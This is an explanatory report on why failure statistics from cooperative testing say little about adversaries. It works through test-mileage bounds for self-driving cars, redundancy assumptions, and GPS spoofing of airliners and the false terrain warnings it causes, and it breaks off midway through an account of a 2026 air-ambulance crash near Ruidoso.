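# Safety evidence from cooperative settings and its limits against adversaries

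## What safety evidence assumes about other agents

Safety evidence is whatever engineers, regulators and insurers use to judge whether a machine or a program is likely to do serious harm. It includes logs of test hours, simulations, service records, analyses of how parts break and, occasionally, mathematical proofs. Most of it comes from cooperative settings, meaning tests or operating environments in which the other agents follow the expected rules, or at least do not try to cause a failure. These agents can still be incompetent, and the evidence includes test cars that meet drunk drivers and chatbots whose users type nonsense. It seldom includes adversaries, which are agents that choose their actions to make the system fail or to profit from its behaviour.

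Computer security developed around adversaries, while designers of aircraft and cars inherited a tradition that treats failure as a matter of chance. A safety figure that is sound in that tradition can mean very little once someone wants the system to fail.

### The kinds of evidence

The simplest safety evidence is a failure rate from testing, which is the share of trials, hours or miles in which the system fails under a stated mix of conditions. People tend to leave out the conditions when they quote the rate. Simulation provides more test hours for less money, but simulated pedestrians and cars follow a programmer's rules or recorded traffic, so a pedestrian who tries to cheat the car appears only if someone thought to write one. Service history, the record of a system after its release, comes from real use, but by then the public has already taken the risk.

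In failure analysis, engineers work out on paper how each component could break, how often and with what result, then combine the answers into a failure rate for the whole system. A formal proof establishes that a property holds for every input that satisfies certain assumptions, which no amount of testing can do, but it doesn't cover inputs that violate them. A developer who wants a licence draws on several of these kinds of evidence to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

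*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which tried to give safety and security engineers a shared vocabulary, requires a specification to state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". That environment includes the other agents. If the specified classes leave out malicious faults, a safety case can be flawless and still cover only accidents.

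### Accident and intent

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the underlying cause. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and security as the combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their most useful term here is vulnerability, which means a fault inside the system that enables a fault from outside to do harm. An outside fault can cause an error only if a vulnerability is already there. A vulnerability may therefore remain in a system for years without causing harm, either because the triggering event is rare in nature or because nobody has yet had a reason to cause it.

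Satellite navigation shows the difference, and Avižienis and colleagues name GPS among the outside services on which a system may depend. A receiver in a tunnel loses the signal by accident. Jamming causes the same loss on purpose, by drowning out the signal. In spoofing, someone sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, so it reports a wrong position while appearing to work normally, which a tunnel would not cause. An engineer who has tested a navigation system against every kind of signal loss has therefore tested it against something close to jamming, but has learned almost nothing about how it handles spoofing.

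A reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes, while a secure program has to work against an intelligent opponent who repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls the first setting Murphy's computer and the second Satan's computer. The second name comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify users and authenticate payments. People keep finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. Protocols this short are too simple for complexity to explain the bugs, which Anderson and Needham attribute to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will.

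### What a clean record shows

Against Murphy, statistics works very well, and it is worth seeing exactly how. Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run of n trials one can ask how large p could be before such luck becomes hard to believe. Taking "hard to believe" as one chance in twenty gives

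(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the approximation very accurate for large n. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications to use the rule. A surgeon with 300 complication-free operations has shown, at 95% confidence, a complication rate below 1 in 100, but many patients would have taken "zero" complications to mean a lower risk than that.

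The best-known application to machines concerns self-driving cars. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how far autonomous cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are no worse. Their formula is the one above solved for n. If C is the confidence wanted and R the probability of getting through any one mile without a death, then

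n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C at 95% and R at 99.9999989%, n is 275 million miles. (The rule of three gives the same figure more quickly, as 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no fatal crashes. Real cars will have fatal crashes during testing, and estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release,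 and recommended adding simulation, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies.

All of these calculations assume that future miles will resemble the miles already driven or, in statistical terms, that the tests and the later use are draws from the same distribution. Thomas (2016) stated this assumption in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a one-line reply on a mailing list for safety engineers. Another member had just read a mileage off the RAND graph, and Thomas added that the figure holds "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers meet. A million test miles in a dry, sunny suburb bound the failure rate only for dry, sunny suburbs.

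*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states the same premise openly in work on AI. Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can happen daily in use. The paper estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. In forecasts of misuse that went from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Extending average-case evidence a hundredfold is a real achievement, but the method still assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the misusers in the experiments do not adapt.

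### What an adversary changes

A system might fail whenever a certain condition arises, and that condition might arise by chance once in ten million encounters. If a developer runs a million tests, the probability of meeting the condition at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or a little under 10%. The developer will therefore probably see no failures and correctly report a failure rate below three in a million. The true rate is thirty times lower than that limit.

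If someone learns what the condition is and can bring it about in one encounter out of a thousand, the failure rate rises ten-thousandfold. If they can bring it about in every encounter, the system always fails, even though the software has not changed since the tests.

Let P(x) be the share of encounters in which condition x arises, and f(x) the probability that the system fails when it does. The average failure rate is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all conditions, while the worst case is the largest value of f(x), however rare x is. By the rule of three, the average is probably below 3/n after n tests without a failure. Failure could still be certain under some conditions, as long as they make up less than 3/n of ordinary encounters in total. An adversary who chooses x also sets P, and can make those conditions common without changing f. The bound then no longer applies, because the tests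 sampled ordinary encounters.

How hard a failure is to find matters more in practice than either average or worst-case performance, because a failure that takes a thousand years to discover is not much of a threat. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured this difficulty for learned controllers in simulation. In one task, the controller had to keep a simulated human body standing. The researchers started it from randomly drawn standing postures and counted a fall as a catastrophe. Across five trained controllers, random testing took a median of about 110,000 episodes to find one fall. The median dropped to 33 episodes when the researchers used records from training, when the controller was clumsier, to guess which postures were risky and tried those first.

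The same controllers fell once in 110,000 episodes under random testing and once in 33 when Uesato and colleagues searched for failures. These figures don't conflict, because the first measures how often falls happen by chance and the second how many episodes it takes to find one by searching. The search used only starting postures that the ordinary random draw could produce, so exotic inputs don't explain the difference. By the rule of three, a tester would have needed over 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, more than it took to train the controller. When Uesato and colleagues compared fifty versions from different stages of training, 36 never fell during random testing, so those tests would have given a developer no grounds for choosing among them.

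A well-designed directed search can also be used to estimate the average failure rate. Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure to correct for how much the search favoured its starting posture, and recovered the ordinary failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, where random testing needed 510,000. But knowing the average failure rate is not enough to predict what a search would find. The standard example is Go programs that play far better than any human but lose to weak opponents who have found the right trick.

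The figure of 33 episodes assumes a searcher who has the developer's training records. A defender could reasonably object that real attackers do not have them. The proper answer is to state a threat model, which sets out what an adversary is assumed to want, know and be able to do. An attacker without the records would presumably need more tries, though the experiment does not show how many. But unlike an accident rate, the effort of finding a failure applies only to the first discovery. After that, the finder can repeat the failure, sell it or post it online, and anyone who reads the post can reproduce it with almost no effort.

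Threat models also differ over whether the adversary learns. A static test uses a fixed set of inputs or attacks, chosen before anyone has seen how the system responds. An adaptive attacker studies the system or its defence and changes approach in response. A defence can do very well on a static test without any cheating, because its designers knew in general terms what the test contained and fixed the problems they had heard of, whereas an adaptive attacker starts with the problems that remain.

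### Two channels, one signal

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one copy to fail would take over a million years on average. Running ten thousand copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. If testing cannot establish such low failure rates, the traditional alternative is redundancy, but the argument for redundancy also has a premise that an adversary can remove.

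So engineers build the system out of less reliable parts. If the aircraft can keep flying on either of two channels, and each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in any hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can test each channel separately in a feasible amount of time.

The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that one component's failure does not make another's more likely. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. That last factor stays at 10⁻⁵ only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli think the assumption is reasonable for hardware that wears out, if the boxes have separate power supplies and are electrically isolated. They think it is unreasonable for design errors, because separate teams of programmers are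 all human and may make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. They describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Although nobody was trying to make the versions fail, they shared far more errors than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

Testing also cannot confirm the independence assumption at the failure rates that matter. Suppose the two channels fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often as multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. As Butler and Finelli point out, a hundred years of testing would most likely never show a joint failure. They also calculate the risk for three versions of a program that vote on each answer, where each version runs once a second and is wrong once in a million executions. The chance of a system failure in an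 hour is about 10⁻⁸ if the versions fail independently, but could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² if they don't.

An adversary targets the factor that independence keeps small, which is the probability that a second instrument fails when the first has failed. An aircraft might carry two satellite receivers from different manufacturers, with separate wiring and power, but one false signal reaches both antennas. If it deceives one receiver, it will quite probably deceive the other, so the second factor rises from 10⁻⁵ to somewhere near 1. The first factor is no longer 10⁻⁵ either, because it depends on whether someone has switched on a transmitter. Voting can make this worse, because two deceived receivers outvote a third instrument that is working properly. The pilots also see the two receivers agree, which they have learned to treat as confirmation.

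Redundancy still helps against an attacker if the channels use different sources of information. For example, an aircraft can pair a satellite receiver with a unit that calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations. The attacker would then have to deceive each one in a different way, provided that neither device corrects itself from the other. Duplicate devices that rely on the same signal protect against hardware failure but not against a false signal, and a failure analysis that lists only components may miss this.

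### Trying again

Accidents do not try again, at least not on purpose. Adversaries do. The usual measure of their progress is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the adversary gets what it wants. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has nearly a 10% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 95% in three hundred. The last figure follows from the rule of three. A tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p, and an attacker needs about the same number of attempts to be fairly sure of exploiting one. Butler and Finelli use the same calculation for flight software that takes in ten or more inputs a second. But an aircraft's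 sampling rate is fixed by design, whereas an attacker with a script can make as many attempts as patience and the defender's rate limits allow.

Real attempts may not be independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. A success rate of 1%, measured over many targets, could mean that every target gives way one time in a hundred, in which case repeated attempts succeed as often as the formula predicts. It could also mean that one target in a hundred always gives way and the other ninety-nine never do, in which case the chance of success across targets remains 1% however large k grows. A single published percentage fits both cases, so a reader who puts it into the formula may badly overstate the danger. The formula understates the danger when an attacker learns from each refusal, because the tenth attempt is then better than the first. Defenders learn too, and may lock an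 account after three tries.

Jones and colleagues use a more general form, in which each query i has its own probability pᵢ and the aggregate risk is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). They distinguish this aggregate risk from the worst-query risk, which is the highest probability for any single query. The aggregate risk can be large even when every individual query has a low probability. Even this form assumes that outcomes are independent given the probabilities, and it requires knowing the probabilities for the queries people will actually send, which nobody knows for an adaptive attacker's next query.

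### What the average is still good for

Engineers who have spent years collecting test miles can reply that they set out to measure accidental risk and did so, and that an adversary somewhere else does not make the measurement false. They are right, and the point matters a good deal on the roads. Roughly 32,000 people a year were dying in American crashes when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and human error caused more than nine crashes in ten. A car that avoids most of those errors saves lives whether or not somebody could trick it. The possibility of sabotage is no reason to dismiss the comparison that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, publishes between its crash counts and a human benchmark.

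Kalra and Paddock listed crashes caused by cyberattack as a new risk that autonomous vehicles might bring, and did not claim that 275 million miles of driving would measure it. Expected failures equal accidental failures plus the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Average-case evidence estimates only the first term. Readers can easily mistake it for the total when a certification standard excludes deliberate attack from its scope.

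Service history is a trickier case because it does include some adversaries, those who attacked the system while it was in service. How often people attack depends on the price of equipment, what they could gain and whether they have heard of others succeeding. Ten years without a failure may be evidence that the system is robust or that nobody had yet bothered to attack it, and the failure count alone is not enough to tell which.

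The opposite mistake is to treat every worst case as an emergency. Regulators don't refuse to license a car because it would crash if someone rammed it with a lorry. A failure that an adversary could cause deserves attention in proportion to how likely it is that someone will want to cause it, be able to, and find it worth the effort. Estimating that likelihood requires judgements about people, which more test driving can't provide.

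## Satellite navigation spoofing and terrain warnings in airliners

Since September 2023, airliners near several war zones have been picking up false GPS signals, most of which military units broadcast to confuse drones. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, brought together 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials to study the problem. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) found no example of anyone targeting a civil aircraft. This is a milder test than a deliberate attack would be, since nobody is studying the airliner or trying to crash it, yet the false signals have disturbed a surprising number of the aircraft's systems.

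### What an airliner takes from the satellites

A GPS receiver finds its position by measuring how long coded signals from satellites take to arrive. A nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 30 centimetres, so timing the code to within a few nanoseconds gives the distance to a satellite to within a few metres, as OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) explains. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The same calculation therefore gives both position and exact time, and a false signal can corrupt both.

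The receiver sends position, velocity and time over a data bus to the aircraft's other systems. These include the flight management system, the computer that holds the route and steers the aircraft through the autopilot. The cockpit clock sets itself from GPS, and a system called ADS-B broadcasts the aircraft's GPS position to controllers and other aircraft. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential systems that use GPS in some way.

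Pilots worry most about the use of satellite navigation in the ground proximity warning system, which is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. The basic version measures height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the surface below, and combines the height and its rate of change with the flap and landing gear settings. It detects only the ground below the aircraft, so it may give little warning of a steep mountain ahead.

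The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) adds a stored database of terrain, obstacles and runways to the basic warning system. Its computer matches the aircraft's position to this database, projects a warning zone ahead of the aircraft, and sounds a caution or a "pull up" when terrain falls inside the zone. If the GPS signal is lost, EGPWS can take its horizontal position from another instrument, but it relies on GPS for altitude.

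### How a false position spreads

Receivers check their data with a standard method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which recalculates the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If the measurements fit together well only when one particular satellite is left out, RAIM identifies that satellite as faulty. Its designers assumed that satellites fail one at a time, which is reasonable for hardware faults. But a spoofer can falsify all the signals and keep them consistent with one another, leaving no disagreement for RAIM to detect.

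Receivers often accept a sudden jump of 60 to 200 nautical miles, which is typical of these encounters, because jamming tends to come first. By the time the false signal arrives, the receiver has lost the real satellites and is searching for a signal again, with no previous position to check the new one against.

The false position then reaches the flight management system, which traditionally ranks GPS first, then radio beacons on the ground, then the inertial reference system, and finally dead reckoning, which carries the last known position forward using speed and heading. A false GPS position also disables the beacons as a backup, because the computer checks them against a stored list of their locations and rejects the real beacons nearby as too far away. More recent systems select the source with the highest accuracy, but this doesn't help much because a spoofed receiver can report high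 integrity.

A spoofed aircraft on autopilot may drift or turn off its route, and the crew may not notice until a controller tells them. In September 2023, one spoofed aircraft nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base. Spoofing can also shift the map on the cockpit display, and several crews reported nearly landing on the wrong one of two parallel runways.

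A self-contained inertial reference system, which tracks the aircraft's own motion, uses no GPS data in flight, so spoofing can give it a false position only if someone aligns it on the ground with a position from a spoofed receiver. Inertial positions drift over time, so from about 2010 manufacturers introduced hybrid units that use GPS to correct the drift. The hybrid position is more accurate on ordinary flights, but it is no longer independent of GPS, so spoofing can corrupt it. Hybrid units also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect, but the flight management system most commonly selects the hybrid one.

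Spoofing can also make the cockpit clock jump to a past date or well into the future. The datalink that controllers and crews use to exchange text messages takes its timestamps from that clock. One of the two datalink networks rejects messages that appear to be too old or from the future, and may end the connection. The other doesn't compare the clocks, and crews can keep using it. Crews who lose the link return to voice radio, which adds to controllers' work, and over the North Atlantic they may have to fly lower and burn more fuel.

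EGPWS receives the false altitude along with the false position. When it compares them with its terrain database, it can calculate that an aircraft at cruising altitude is about to hit the ground, and the crew hears "pull up" while miles above it. Some weather radars take their GPS data from the EGPWS computer, so the error can also reach them. Crews have reported large storm clouds ahead that the radar did not show, although radio interference around spoofing areas might also explain this.

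Switching off the GPS input to the flight management system does not turn off the receiver or protect EGPWS, though many pilots believe it does both. OPSGROUP found that crews can isolate the receiver only from the flight management system.

### Faults that outlast the false signal

Spoofing can continue to affect a receiver after the aircraft flies out of range. Each satellite broadcasts data on its orbit, called the ephemeris, with a timestamp that the receiver uses to determine when the data will expire. Without a correct ephemeris, the receiver cannot turn a signal's travel time into a useful distance.

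OPSGROUP describes a worst case in which a receiver stores false ephemerides, dated some hours ahead, for satellites that are really below the horizon. The aircraft leaves the area, the receiver finds the real satellites overhead, and position and time look right again. An hour or more later, some of the satellites with false stored data rise into view. Their true broadcast data carry an earlier timestamp than the false data in memory, so the receiver keeps the false data and combines real signals with wrong orbits. The position gets worse as more of these satellites rise and the good ones set. RAIM can discard one bad satellite, but it fails when most of them are bad.

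A cold restart would clear the memory, but most receivers in this state perform only a warm restart, which keeps the orbital data. Something like this may have happened to United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft encountered spoofing early in the flight and broadcast a jagged track for the rest of the journey. A working receiver would not produce such a track, nor would an inertial system, which drifts smoothly. OPSGROUP inferred the cause from the shape of the track and calls the scenario plausible. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, reports from data on about 370,000 flights that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in "a significant number of cases".

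The EGPWS computer can keep part of the false position or altitude in its own memory after the receiver has fully recovered, so a false alert may come hours later, on approach to an airport where there is no spoofing. Some operators let crews reset the computer by pulling its circuit breaker and have seen no further false alerts on those flights, though this evidence is anecdotal. Manufacturers and regulators have historically preferred pilots to stay seated and not touch circuit breakers. On some aircraft, including the Airbus A330, the panel is outside the cockpit.

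### Lost signals and false signals

Designers and airlines planned for the loss of GPS. When jamming drowns out the signal, the receiver stops giving a position and the crew sees messages showing which functions have failed. Inertial and radio navigation have historically been accurate enough for cruising flight everywhere, including over oceans. The vast majority of airports still have approaches that use ground equipment, and terrain warnings fall back to the basic radio altimeter mode.

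A spoofed receiver keeps producing positions in the right format, with nothing to mark them as bad, so backup modes triggered by a failure message don't start. No standard cockpit warning identifies spoofing. The crew must infer it from side effects such as a jump in the clock, a wind reading that makes no sense, a turn that nobody commanded, or a tablet that shows a different position from the aircraft's. IATA considers spoofing a greater safety risk than jamming because crews find it harder and slower to detect.

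A monitor can detect a missing signal by checking that signal alone, but to detect a false one it needs another source that the spoofer doesn't reach and a rule for choosing between them when they disagree. A strict threshold for disagreement will discard good GPS data whenever the inertial unit has drifted, while a loose one will accept small false shifts. Almost any threshold would catch a jump of 60 miles, provided that the system still has a trustworthy position for comparison, but this doesn't show that the same check would stop someone deliberately targeting aircraft.

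### How many flights

OPSGROUP reported an average of about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The total from 15 July to 15 August was 41,000. Researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the firm SkAI Data Services estimated these numbers from the positions that aircraft broadcast over ADS-B. The estimates include flights that received a false position, whether or not it caused any danger, and omit spoofing that leaves no trace in the broadcasts.

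The daily number of spoofed flights in early 2024 is less certain than the increase that followed. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024), published in July, gave 200 flights a day for January to March and about 900 for April to June, whereas the September report gives 300 for the two quarters together. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, adds to the confusion. It cites the September report for more than 3,000 incidents of spoofing and jamming a day in August 2024, twice the number of spoofed flights that OPSGROUP gave.

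The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted roughly 6,000 reports of interference for 2025, about a quarter of them from aircraft on approach. The total depends on reporting habits as well as on interference. In its guidance, EASA (2026) lets operators choose not to report jamming that had no effect on safety, but still asks them to report every spoofing event. Crews told OPSGROUP that they had stopped reporting because they saw spoofing all the time. One estimate for 2026 is that interference affects about 900 flights a day. Since interference includes jamming, this figure can't be compared directly with OPSGROUP's 1,500 spoofed flights, and its match with OPSGROUP's figure for the spring of 2024 is a coincidence.

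Reported jamming events were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported spoofing incidents were 193% higher, according to the press release for IATA's annual safety report (IATA, 2026). Both figures come from IATA's Incident Data eXchange, which collects incident reports from airlines. Secondary reports disagree about these figures, and translation may explain some of the disagreement. The Chinese version of the release, *国际航协发布 2025 年全球商业航空安全报告* (IATA, 2026), describes the 67% with the same word that it uses for interference in general.

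Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) reported older IATA figures, quoting the association's director general, Willie Walsh, as saying that interference rose by 175% and spoofing by 500% between 2023 and 2024. If the older and newer figures share a baseline, spoofing reports were six times the 2023 level in 2024 and about three times the 2023 level in 2025, so they roughly halved in a year. Spoofing may really have declined, IATA may have revised its baseline, or crews may have grown tired of filing reports.

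Data recorded automatically on aircraft do not depend on tired crews to report problems. IATA's flight data programme recorded 39.9 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, a rise of 43% in two years. But the programme counts only lost signals, and in February 2026 IATA was still developing a measure for false ones.

The places where spoofing is most common also change. In OPSGROUP's month of data, the airspace around Cyprus had the most spoofed flights, 5,655. In EASA's ranking for the 30 days to 25 November 2026, Cyprus came 46th of 49, while Ankara was first and Yangon second. EASA ranks regions by the share of aircraft that broadcast poor position quality, so the comparison is loose. Still, an airline that had planned its 2026 flights around a 2024 map would have prepared for the wrong places. Unlike failure rates for worn bearings,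 spoofing rates can also shift because of a single event. Spoofing over the Black Sea fell significantly in August 2024 after Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig from which Russian forces had been transmitting.

### When "pull up" is usually false

OPSGROUP named the degraded ground proximity warning as its greatest safety concern and called the number of false alerts "astounding". Some of the harm is direct, because pilots learn to respond to "pull up" by immediately climbing hard. At cruising altitude an aircraft may have little speed to spare for such a climb, and some crews saw their speed fall rapidly into the red. People not wearing seatbelts can be hurt, and an aircraft that climbs without warning may enter the path of another. One control centre recorded 36 EGPWS activations and 8 uncoordinated climbs due to spoofing in the first seven months of 2024.

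The indirect harm, that pilots may come to distrust genuine warnings, is harder to count and may be worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that terrain really threatens an aircraft on one approach in a million, that EGPWS always catches it, and that false alerts occur on one approach in 100,000. One alert in eleven is then genuine. If spoofing raises the false alerts to one approach in 100, only about one alert in 10,000 is genuine. A pilot who has heard a dozen false alerts has good reason to doubt the thirteenth. In cloud near high ground the pilot should still climb, because an unnecessary climb does very little harm compared with hitting a mountain, but it is hard to keep responding that way when every previous warning has been false.

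Crews told the workgroup that they had begun to distrust alerts and react to them late. By July 2024, according to OPSGROUP, many crews were inhibiting EGPWS altogether. OPSGROUP feared that the distrust would spread to basic-mode alerts, which come from the radio altimeter and remain reliable during spoofing. Crews who received false collision alerts over Washington in March 2025 had a similar problem with a different warning system.

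OPSGROUP advises crews to switch off the terrain warning system's look-ahead function at cruising altitude, where there is normally no terrain to hit, if their company's procedures allow it. Crews may then forget to switch it back on before descending. OPSGROUP suggests setting reminders by waypoint or coordinates rather than time, since the aircraft's clock may be wrong.

OPSGROUP also proposed changing pilots' training so that they take a short period, "even 5 seconds", to assess the situation before responding to a warning. This pause could prevent a violent climb at cruising altitude or in clear daylight with the ground in view. But a genuine warning may leave only seconds to react, and pilots trained to pause may do so when the danger is real. OPSGROUP's concern about low-speed climbs is well founded, but a pause that applied only at cruising altitude would remove much of the danger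 with less risk of delaying the response to a genuine warning. Any such change would also affect flights that never go near a spoofer.

### Procedures and repairs

For now, protection against spoofing depends mostly on the crew. OPSGROUP suggests that pilots start preparing about 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before an affected area. Where the aircraft and the manufacturer's procedures allow it, they remove GPS from the flight management system, turn off the hybrid inertial mode and set the clock to run on its own. Inside the area, they navigate by beacons and inertial position and ask controllers to confirm where they are. Afterwards, they wait for perhaps ten minutes of normal readings before restoring the settings, and avoid approaches that require GPS unless they are certain that everything works. The routine depends on knowing where the spoofing is, which can change from day to day.

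In the fourth revision of its safety bulletin on interference, issued on 3 July 2026, EASA asks operators to train crews on jamming and spoofing and to make sure that procedures without satellite navigation are available. It also asks manufacturers to assess how repeated interference affects their products, and air traffic organisations to keep ground beacons and landing systems running. The advice to keep the beacons goes against the industry's long trend of retiring them as satellite navigation improved. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sent operators a safety alert in January 2024 on recognising disruption and switching to other means of navigation. FAA staff also took part in OPSGROUP's workgroup.

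In *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, Boeing engineers Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026) describe a GPS Event Monitor that runs in the aircraft's maintenance system and logs the symptoms of interference and where they occurred. Boeing receives these logs and is using them in a three-phase strategy to reduce the effects of interference on its aircraft. The logs fill a gap in the other data, because pilots may not report interference and counts of lost signals miss cases where the receiver gives a false position.

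According to OPSGROUP, some manufacturers were working on software changes in 2024. EGPWS could better handle false data left over from spoofing, and receivers could check a newly acquired signal against the stored time and satellite orbits before accepting it. Isolating the receiver from every other system would take longer because it requires a new design. Changes to the electronics must also pass certification, which has separate standards for deliberate attack.

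OPSGROUP's preferred hardware is an antenna that can block signals from the direction of the spoofer, at an estimated $10,000 to $100,000 each, but American export controls and the need for airworthiness approval hinder its adoption. Receivers that use more satellite systems and frequencies would be easier to introduce, and IATA lists them among the measures that can improve reliability. OPSGROUP expects no realistic protection from them in the medium or long term. Spoofers mostly leave the newer frequencies alone because few receivers use them and each extra frequency requires more transmitter power, but they can transmit on those frequencies too once airliners depend on them. IATA's position is defensible in the short term and OPSGROUP's over a longer period, but a test against the signals of 2024 would make the new receivers look safer than they are likely to remain. Encrypting or authenticating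 the signals would give more durable protection, since a spoofer couldn't get around it by changing frequency.

### Why most of these flights land safely

Almost all affected flights reach their destination without injury to anyone, in large part because the remaining safety layers still work. Franklin (2026) writes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's air operations community, that the aircraft remains fully controllable and that interference does not mean aviation is becoming unsafe. IATA credits redundant systems with keeping operations safe. The control centre that logged those 36 EGPWS activations received 2,021 reports of jamming and spoofing in the same period, and only 382 aircraft needed a controller to steer them. Airlines registered in the Middle East and North Africa, some of which fly through heavy interference every day, had one accident in 2025, when an aircraft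 left the runway. Their fatality risk has been zero since 2019.

This is good evidence that spoofing, as it currently happens, is survivable, but weaker evidence about how much risk it adds. If none of the 41,000 flights spoofed in the summer of 2024 ended in an accident, the rule of three puts the accident rate for spoofed flights below about one in 13,700, at 95% confidence. IATA's rate for all flights in 2025 was one accident in about 760,000, so a month without accidents is compatible with a risk up to about 55 times the normal rate. At 1,500 spoofed flights a day, it would take more than four years without any accident to bring the bound down to the ordinary rate, and about 26 years to do the same for fatal accidents alone. Two flights have also crashed fatally while GPS jamming was present, although the jamming may not have caused either crash.

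Conditions that summer also favoured a clean safety record. The weather was mostly good in the affected areas, so pilots could often see the ground and the runway. OPSGROUP warned that winter would bring cloud and icing, when crews need their instruments more. It was also concerned about an engine failure or a fire on an aircraft that had already lost its terrain warnings, datalink and part of its navigation. No captain would agree to depart in an aircraft in that condition, but a crew that encounters spoofing in flight may have to land one.

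## Two fatal flights with GPS jamming present

An air ambulance crashed in New Mexico in May 2026 while the American military was jamming GPS in the area. In December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 lost GPS over Russia before something struck it, and it crashed in Kazakhstan. People have blamed the jamming for the deaths in both crashes, with much better grounds for the one in New Mexico.

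### The air ambulance near Ruidoso

The main source on the New Mexico crash is the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released in June. The aircraft was a King Air C90, a small twin-engined turboprop registered as N249CP. At 23:01 on 13 May its crew received a call to collect a patient from Sierra Blanca Regional Airport, near the mountain town of Ruidoso. Two pilots and two flight nurses took off from Roswell at 23:52. The sky was clear, with ten miles' visibility and no moon.

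Their briefing contained a notice that GPS might be unavailable until 00:29 because of military activity at White Sands Missile Range. At 10,000 feet the affected area extended 240 nautical miles from the range, and the destination was less than 70 from its centre. The briefing also included a notice that the airport's automatic weather station was out of service.

At 23:58 the aircraft's ADS-B position reports slowed from one every two or three seconds to about one a minute. Two minutes later a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude of 12,000 feet. The pilot replied that they were correcting the altitude, had lost GPS and would need a heading. The controller gave them one and asked which approach they wanted. The pilot first requested an approach that requires GPS, then changed to the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the ground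 to guide aircraft to the runway.

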